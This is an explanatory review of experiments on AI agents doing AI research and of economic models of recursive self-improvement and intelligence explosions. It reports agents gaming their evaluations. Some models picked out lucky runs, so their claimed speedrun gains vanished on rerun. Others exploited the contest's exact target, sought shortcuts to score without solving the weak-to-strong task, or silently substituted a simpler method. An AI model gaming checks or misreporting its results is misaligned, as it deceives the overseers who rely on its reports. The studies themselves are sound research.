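In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human would produce the same improvement. Agents tend to make some quick gains and then stall, while people go on finding improvements, so agents outperform people only on budgets below the horizon. If agents stopped falling behind at large budgets, there would be no horizon. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI R&D, many people would call the work automated.

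METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight high-end chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The model is tiny by industry standards, but the contest has produced at least one widely adopted idea, a training rule called Muon.

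To estimate the cost of human progress, METR asked two prolific contributors how long they had spent on six of their records. The work had taken 142 hours and produced a combined speed-up of 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, and scaled up its estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR's final figure was about 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

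The records probably took more time than this, because one contributor had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average.

METR then started six models from record 78, which dates from March 2026 and trains the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but they had only picked out lucky runs, and their gains disappeared when METR reran the final code. The other four made real gains and had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1 per cent. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a speed-up of about 4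 per cent.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes from these two models and judged about 70 per cent of the ideas good enough to adopt. Those ideas accounted for about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer particularly liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the timings in its training logs. But much of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, largely by recombining a few settings. Both models also found tricks that depended on the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the network when it had almost reached that target.

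The horizons are uncertain because they rest on an assumption about how much people must spend to gain 1 per cent. If that were $1,000, the figure for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if it were $10,000, the figure would rise to $14,400. The speed-up of 1.5 per cent does not depend on this assumption, but it is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the contest. METR's agents spent 70 to 90 per cent of most budgets on experiments, probably wastefully, though METR doubts that a more economical setup would have raised the maximum speed-up. Some of the easiest gains may already have gone, since earlier agents had contributed to the starting code. Whether automated research can sustain its own progress depends heavily on how quickly such returns diminish.

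The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which might have done better. The experiment also did not test people working with AI, which is how laboratories normally use it.

METR had to throw out an earlier set of runs, which began from a November 2024 record, because the models had prior knowledge of the improvements that followed. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR found no sign that any model had knowledge of the records after number 78, so it treats the later gains as genuine discoveries. Prior knowledge can affect any test that uses a public problem with a published solution.

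### Post-training a 30-billion-parameter model

The speedrun's model has only 124 million weights, so an agent can test an idea in minutes. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 30 billion weights, and a single trial took hours or days. The Amazon researchers entered their system in a public contest to make one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models better at logic puzzles.

The system ran for four rounds. In each round, eight identical agents started from the same code. One ran it unchanged to measure the noise, while the other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as changing the mix of training data or the training schedule. Another agent then collected the results, and a controlling agent used them to write instructions for the next round. Shi and colleagues report that once the starting code was ready, nobody intervened until the final submission.

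| Stage | Score on the system's internal test | Score on the public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Round 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Round 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Round 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Round 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The system's final score ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, just behind the best human entry at 0.87. The agents raised the score by 0.06, which Live Science called modest. The gain was small in absolute terms, but the best human entry was only 0.07 above the starting code.

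In round 3, the agents raised the internal score to a record, mostly by getting better at equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The controlling agent then changed its instructions to ask for changes that might lower the internal score as long as they raised the leaderboard score, and the leaderboard score went up again. Shi and colleagues see this as evidence of discovery because the system revised what it counted as evidence.

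That claim is too strong, because the controlling agent's fixed rules already required it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to use the gap between the two scores as a guide. The system sensibly applied this principle to a case its designers had not foreseen, which is useful, but it did not have to discover the principle. It also consulted the leaderboard between rounds, so the final 0.86 may slightly overstate its performance.

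People had already checked the starting code and fixed the problems that would have stopped a run from working at all. Each round started again from that code instead of the best model so far, so only the lessons accumulated. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that handed unfinished work to one another, but this made it too hard to tell which change had caused which result. The evidence comes from one campaign, with one base model and one contest. The team has since run the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but it had no human results to compare with and claims only that the process worked from end to end.

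### An open problem with an automatic score

An experiment at Anthropic gave agents more freedom. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked them how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody knows the best method, but a simple formula can score any proposal:

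performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score after training on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

A result of 0 means the strong model, the student, does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. Their best result was 0.23 on a task that involved predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, training models and sharing their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

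Wen and colleagues had expected some of the successful ideas to fail. In one, an agent examined the strong model's internal representations of the training examples, then kept the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit those representations. This method scored 0.75.

The comparison with the two researchers is uneven because the agents worked for many more hours, had the researchers' code to start from, and could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. In the successful run, each agent was also given a different research direction to start with. Without this, the agents soon settled on a few familiar approaches, made slower progress and finished with a lower score. Even so, $18,000 is not much for a result so far above the human baseline.

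The agents also looked for ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could choose it without learning anything from the weak teacher. On programming questions, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. Wen and colleagues chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to cheat on.

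The methods transferred less well than the 0.97 might suggest. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to the mathematics and programming tasks. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on programming. They then tried a method that had scored 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. The original experiment used a strong model with 4 billion weights and a weak one with half a billion. (In other work, Anthropic has used automated researchers to correct alignment failures in models.)

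### Research that people have to judge

Most research questions have no formula for scoring the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions. The questions came from unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

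One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was prepared for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits, and could start helper agents, search the web and ask AI tools to review its drafts.

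The agents did all the engineering the research required. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in the software that ran them. Their success with the engineering surprised the team's collaborators. Before seeing any results, 9 of the 11 who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

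The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, abandoned them when the results were poor, and moved on to something less interesting. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed there, which Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called "a huge leap".

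The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, when they needed to go back and try something else. It is hard to tell how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Both agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

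Kirgis and colleagues also gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own Codex software. This agent found real data of the right kind instead of relying on artificial examples, but otherwise it had much the same weaknesses. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, and left only a few hundred dollars of it for writing the paper.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written the submissions. The reviewers may also have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected the study's design or their reading of the results. They have published the reviews and much of the supporting material so others can check their work.

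A more serious problem is that no person attempted either question under the same conditions. The original papers took months and used far more computing power, so a good researcher with six days might also have written a poor one. The instructions also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed. Still, lack of time does not explain why an agent would stop exploring after 5 hours or finish with most of its money left.

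Models from 2025 had more trouble with the practical work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the planning and Claude Code doing most of the implementation and writing. Three failed. In one, the agent was supposed to combine a complex planning method with a learned model of an environment. When training hit a time limit, the agent treated the delay as a fault and substituted a simpler standard method, so it was no longer testing the original idea. Agents also kept going back to outdated commands and software libraries despite instructions to use newer ones.

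The fourth attempt led to a paper on why one way of detecting jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) can fail. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers considered it a borderline acceptance. People had chosen the research areas, stopped most of the failing experiments and helped edit the paper, partly to tone down its claims.

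Trehan and Chopra reported three failures alongside their one success, which makes the success easier to interpret. A developer can cheaply generate many papers, submit them all and announce only the acceptances. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite trials in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

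These experiments show that agents do well when a program can check their success and badly when someone has to judge it. An automatic check lets an agent make hundreds of attempts and keep whatever works. Without one, the agent has to decide whether a disappointing result means that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too weak to test it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents were much too quick to conclude that the idea was wrong. But even a good check doesn't guarantee large gains, as the speedrun showed, and agents may exploit its flaws.

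How much this matters in practice depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI becomes very good at certain kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement, in which case the kinds it is weak at would hold back the feedback loop. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is already good at this.

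### Choosing a better next step than the researcher

Anthropic has also tried to test research judgement directly, one decision at a time. It took records of sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose what to do next. Another Claude, with access to the rest of the session, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

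For these 129 decisions, Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a mistake, which gave the models an advantage. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. On another 127 decisions, where the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

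The model's overall win rate could therefore fall almost anywhere between these figures, depending on the mix of cases. Suppose it wins 64 per cent of comparisons when the researcher makes a poor choice and 20 per cent otherwise. If half of all choices are poor, it wins 42 per cent overall. If one in ten is poor, it wins about 24 per cent. It would win half only if about 68 per cent of choices were poor. This calculation is rough, since many real decisions fall between the two groups and the 20 per cent figure covers several models. But it shows why the 64 per cent figure does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

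The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, because both models faced the same decisions. It suggests that newer models are getting better at finding an alternative when a researcher is pursuing the wrong approach, though the judge was again a Claude model. To benefit from this, researchers would also need to know when to take the model's advice. Anthropic could identify the bad decisions afterwards because it knew how each session had ended, which the researchers did not know at the time.

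## When would AI-built AI make progress faster and faster?

If AI doubled every researcher's productivity and then got no better at research, AI would advance faster than before, but its progress would not keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to raise researchers' productivity by more than enough to make up for the next one being harder to find. Economists had already built a model of these two opposing effects to describe human research.

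### Research by people alone

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency, which they call A. How much A rises in a year depends on the number of researchers and on the level that A has already reached. A common version is

yearly improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ is at most 1, and below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts ("stepping on toes"). The number β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out ("fishing out").

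If a laboratory's staff never grows and β is one half, doubling A raises the yearly improvement by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. But A itself has doubled, so its percentage growth rate falls by 29 per cent. To keep the growth rate steady, the laboratory has to keep hiring. Jones explained the steady growth of technology in much the same way, pointing out that the population looking for ideas had grown too.

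Progress speeds up with no new researchers if the elasticity of the yearly improvement with respect to A is above 1. In the formula, this elasticity is 1 − β. Economists have found it to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that find the same for software and AI algorithms, as long as nothing else feeds back into the research.

### Adding AI to the research team

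With AI in the laboratory, something else does feed back. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Its strength is the product of its links, and it adds to the direct effect in Jones's model:

total elasticity = direct effect of A on new improvements + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on new improvements)

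If human labour and compute stay fixed, AI progress keeps accelerating when the total is above 1. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, as in the laboratory above, 1 per cent better algorithms make the model 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.3 per cent to the yearly improvement. The loop then contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the total is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Progress that would have slowed down without the loop now speeds up, even though the staff is the same size and people may still be doing most of the work.

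If the total elasticity stays at E, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. Small differences in E lead to very different growth over time. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months for every value of E.

| Total elasticity | Each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | 5.8 years |
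| 1.0 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2, 20.9 | 20.2 years |

At 1.2, each doubling is enough shorter than the last that an unlimited number would fit into a little under eight years, about 7.7 times the length of the first. At 1.0, growth is exponential. At 0.8, growth continues forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The three laboratories would be hard to tell apart at first, because their second doublings would differ in length by less than four months.

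The elasticity is unlikely to stay constant. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress might accelerate for a while, but even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and they expect spurts because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others.

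### Is the loop strong enough today?

Nobody can measure the total elasticity directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three parts that somebody might estimate:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

This product passes 1 exactly when the total elasticity does. Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments into a single quantity.

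The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in effort. By one estimate, efficiency has tripled every year. The staff of the leading laboratories and the stock of AI chips have each grown at roughly that rate, so Cunningham and colleagues put the return at 1. The method assumes that progress has been fairly steady, as it was in the years the data come from.

For the response of capability to efficiency, they assume that better algorithms help a model as much as the equivalent amount of extra training compute. They then look at how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with compute. The slope is about 6.5, which means that doubling the effective compute adds about 4.5 points and a tenfold increase adds about 15. (Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so that one extra point is a fixed percentage gain.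 A different definition would change the 6.5 but not the overall verdict.)

With these values, the product exceeds 1 if research effort rises by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for each ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

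There is almost no direct evidence on this last quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from staff surveys. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold uplift in spring 2026, which is about 9 per cent a point, compounded over those 16 points. Research effort would have had to rise roughly tenfold to meet the condition over the whole period.

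They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. The estimate is generous to AI in at least two ways. Staff probably overstate their uplift, and the uplift applies only to labour, while research effort also includes compute. With the formula that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, a fourfold uplift raises effort by a factor of only 2.1, or about 5 per cent for each of the 16 points. The fourfold uplift also comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

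### How far the verdict depends on the inputs

In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. For two of its inputs, other published estimates are far from the values they used. One recent estimate puts algorithmic progress at 10 times a year across the whole training process, which would raise the return to research from 1 to 2.1. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, compared with the 4 times reported by Anthropic's staff. The next table is a simple calculation from these alternatives and does not come from the paper. The last two columns give the strength of the loop as a percentage of what the condition requires.

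| Algorithmic progress a year | Required rise in effort per ECI point | Strength with fourfold uplift (9% a point) | Strength with twofold uplift (4% a point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 56% | 28% |
| 10 times | 7% | 118% | 59% |

The conclusion reverses in only one of the four cases, which combines the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress with an uplift that is probably too high. In the least favourable case, the loop is between three and four times too weak. An intermediate estimate of algorithmic progress, 3.5 times a year, makes little difference because it lowers the required rise only to 13 per cent.

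The tenfold estimate also fits badly with the rest of the calibration. If efficiency rose tenfold every year and the slope were 6.5, better algorithms alone would add 15 ECI points a year. Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16, and some of that gain must have come from growth in training compute. The higher rate of progress therefore probably implies a lower slope, which would push the required rise in effort back up.

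Research effort may have grown faster than threefold, which would make the condition harder to meet. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they think the share is still low and their figure for algorithmic progress is from 2024. If total effort had grown fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, each ECI point would need to add 23 per cent.

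Another way to estimate the missing number is to look at spending. Older studies imply that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, the resulting rise in research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running models. To reach 15 per cent, a laboratory would have to spend about half of its research budget on running models if a point is worth 30 per cent more copies, and all of it if a point is worth 15 per cent more. With a tenth of the budget, the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak. No laboratory has published its share, and the studies date from before the current generation of agents. Still, this method gives no reason to think the survey-based estimate is too low.

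The best counterargument is that 9 per cent is an average, and an ECI point gained in 2026 may well add more to research than one gained in early 2025, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In October, Anthropic's staff put their uplift from the company's best internal model at about 12 times, double their figure for Mythos 5. At the required 15 per cent a point, effort doubles about every 4.5 points. If the two models were closer together than that, the staff's estimates, taken at face value, would put the most recent gains above the requirement. Such self-reports are very weak evidence, and the part of research that depends on compute would again reduce the effect, but they do show that an average can quickly go out of date.

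So the calibration suggests that AI-built AI would probably not yet make progress faster and faster, though the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Whitfill and Cunningham consider the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What full automation would change

Self-sustaining acceleration does not require full automation. A laboratory where staff still chose every project would meet the condition if each ECI point made the whole organisation 15 per cent more productive.

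To see why it is not sufficient either, replace the human researchers in Jones's formula with AI. The number of AI researchers that a laboratory can run depends on how many chips it has and how efficiently its models use them. If the chips stay the same and efficiency doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what follows from putting L = chips × A into the formula:

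yearly improvement in A = δ × chips^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Replacing human researchers with AI raises the elasticity from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, the elasticity is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If λ is 0.4 instead, the elasticity is 0.9 and progress keeps slowing, even with AI doing all the research.

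The ratio λ/β is the return to research from the previous calculation. Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate is exactly 1, which would put a fully automated laboratory on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. If AI progress also needs experiments that extra AI researchers cannot replace, and labour's exponent is 0.55, the return would have to be above 1.8 for progress to speed up. If research effort triples every year, efficiency would then have to grow by a factor of more than 7 a year, which lies between the published estimates.

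*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is the most direct attempt to answer this question from historical data. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Eth and Davidson ask whether better software could cause an intelligence explosion on existing chips. Such an explosion would not depend on AI building better chips, which sceptics often argue it could not do fast enough.

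Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the usual test for whether progress would accelerate, which compares growth in the quality of algorithms with growth in the research inputs behind it. If quality has grown faster, returns must be high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, and progress should accelerate once better algorithms themselves multiply the research input. Eth and Davidson concluded that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Their conclusion is compatible with the finding that the elasticity is below 1 for human research, because automation adds λ to it.

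Their evidence is thinner than the number of papers using it might suggest. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden, says that both works draw heavily on estimates from a single 2024 study by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent, as one would expect for a quantity whose best estimate is close to the boundary.

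Sceptics expect the growing difficulty of research to outweigh the gains from more capable AI. In the essay *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam started from computational complexity, with protein folding as his example. Some problems require computation that grows much faster than the size of the problem. If it grows with the cube of the size, doubling the computing power is enough for a problem only 26 per cent larger. If designing better minds is like this, each generation of AI would be much harder to build than the last, and β would be large. Algorithmic efficiency has so far kept pace with research effort, which is evidence against difficulty rising very steeply over the range that laboratories have explored, but only weak evidence about difficulty beyond that range.

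Ord also notes that when A stands for efficiency, the model describes a laboratory that can run more and more AI researchers, none of them cleverer than the first. He calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was the better use of their effort.

### Revenue and chips

The analysis so far holds the supply of chips fixed, which isolates the effect of AI on its own development. In practice, a more capable model brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, which help produce a more capable model. Revenue can also pay for more training data. When Cunningham and colleagues include these channels, progress accelerates if the combined strength of the software and economic loops exceeds 1, even if each is too weak by itself.

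Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model this in an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one makes the others more productive. Better chips help software research, and better software helps chip design. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they automate software research completely and research in other sectors by only 5 per cent, and growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but that condition is much of what sceptics doubt.

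According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth is explosive if every dollar the economy spends on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Today, adding machines without adding workers to use them adds less and less output. AI weakens that limit when it can do the workers' tasks.

Forethought considers the loops that involve hardware more likely to sustain acceleration. It judges the chance that AI could do so by improving chip technology alone to be about 65 per cent, and by expanding chip production alone to be about 80 per cent. The order makes sense because a factory can make more of an existing chip without new ideas, so the growing scarcity of ideas matters less. These loops are also slower because they depend on factories and power stations.

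The economic loop is clearly operating within individual AI companies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, laboratories' revenue has about tripled each year, although investors still fund most of their spending, which therefore depends on expectations. The loop is still hard to see in the economy as a whole. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

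The software loop, though, could accelerate with little effect on the economy. It needs only the abilities that help AI find better algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI might improve faster and faster at optimising code and solving mathematical problems, where it can check its answers, while its usefulness in messier work improved at the old rate. Progress on benchmarks would then accelerate but do little to help the economic loop.

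In a review of research on growth, the economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

### Why the length of a development cycle matters

A better algorithm starts helping researchers only once a new model that uses it is ready. The equations above ignore this delay and treat improvement as continuous. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, includes the delay in its model.

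Burtsev borrows an idea from epidemiology, where the reproduction number is how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Suppose a discovery gives a laboratory's AI slightly more research ability than it would otherwise have had. The reproduction number tells us whether that lead grows or shrinks as it passes through successive models:

reproduction number = (potential feedback × share passed on) / growth in difficulty

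In a hypothetical case, a small gain in capability could raise research productivity by 3 per cent, but half of this is lost because some results fail their tests or never make it into the next model. The same gain also uses up some of the easier ideas, which lowers productivity by 0.75 per cent. The reproduction number is the remaining 1.5 per cent increase divided by the 0.75 per cent decrease, which is 2. The lead grows from one generation to the next if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

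This is very close to Cunningham and colleagues' condition, since both papers compare the strength of the feedback with the growth in difficulty. Burtsev's version highlights the share passed on, which depends as much on how the laboratory is organised as on the model. A laboratory where people review everything quickly may pass on more than a laboratory where agents work alone and produce unusable results.

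In Burtsev's model, the lead can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, however many researchers and chips the laboratory has. Burtsev assumes a cycle of six months, which he considers plausible but did not measure. With a reproduction number of 2, the lead can then at most double every six months. If the number is 1.2, the lead can grow by at most 20 per cent per cycle, so doubling takes almost two years at best. More resources bring the laboratory closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback can raise it.

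The lead grows very slowly near the threshold, so a laboratory could cross it without anyone noticing. A laboratory could also progress quickly while staying below the threshold, because in the basic model more money and staff raise the speed without changing the reproduction number. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with a reproduction number above or below 1. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether each gain in research ability adds more to the next gain than the one before did.

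Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but the system reaches an arbitrary "superintelligence" level after 74 years, compared with 96 years without feedback. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to predict dates. In other simulations, the reproduction number rises above 1, then falls again as the ideas available within one approach to AI run out. A scientific breakthrough could start another rise.

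Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose two of them each have a reproduction number of 0.7, too low for either to sustain an acceleration alone, but each also gains 0.4 units of progress from every unit the other makes. If both advance by one unit, each advances by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round. This is above the threshold of 1, so together they can sustain an acceleration. A calculation for Anthropic or OpenAI alone could miss this.

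Ord examines how the delay affects the most extreme forms of growth. In the table of doublings, a total elasticity of 1.2 gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. That requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in the same period. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time, and proves that if it can't fall below some minimum above zero, no feedback process can reach infinity in finite time, however much each round adds.

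If capability improves in rounds of fixed length, it stays finite on every date, but that may be little comfort because it can still grow very fast. Suppose each round takes six months and raises a system's capability by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after two and a half years. With continuous improvement, the same rule would produce a singularity, where capability becomes infinite by a finite date.

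Reaching infinity in a finite time would require the length of each round to shrink towards zero quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers run on computers that double in speed, and their work produces each doubling, then each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first took two years, infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. But each generation of chips would also have to take half as long to build as the last, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

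He considers a different path more plausible, in which progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human research. Self-sustaining acceleration begins as AI takes over more of the work, making each round shorter and raising the growth rate. It ends when the rounds cannot get any shorter. Growth is then exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it levels off as the system approaches some limit.

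In a narrow class of continuous equations, growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity. If the yearly improvement is proportional to A × log A, the doubling times shrink roughly like the series 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, whose sum has no limit. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom many people associate with the singularity, preferred this form because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

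Whether growth would reach a singularity depends on how the elasticity behaves at every future level of capability, which nobody can infer from a few recent models. A measured elasticity above 1 is evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is evidence against it, but Ord stresses that neither is conclusive, particularly because the measurements are noisy and the estimates are close to 1. He suggests that laboratories should also have to report their generation times, which are easier to measure.

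The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even though the model might still be worse than people at learning new skills or at creative work.

AI progress could also become dangerously fast without meeting any of these conditions. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, the total elasticity could remain at 1 or below, but each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

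## What could stop progress from speeding up?

A feedback loop that speeds up AI progress could later weaken, because better AI does not automatically supply everything research needs. Some steps may still need a person, testing new ideas requires chips, and agents may run out of improvements they can find.

### Work that AI does not speed up

Amdahl's law comes from computer architecture, where it gives the most that a program can gain from extra processors when only part of it can run in parallel. The same formula describes a research project in which AI speeds up only part of the work:

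overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose AI makes 90 per cent of the work 10 times as fast. That part now takes 9 per cent of the original time and the rest still takes 10 per cent, so the project runs 5.3 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the remaining 10 per cent would still limit the speed-up to 10 times.

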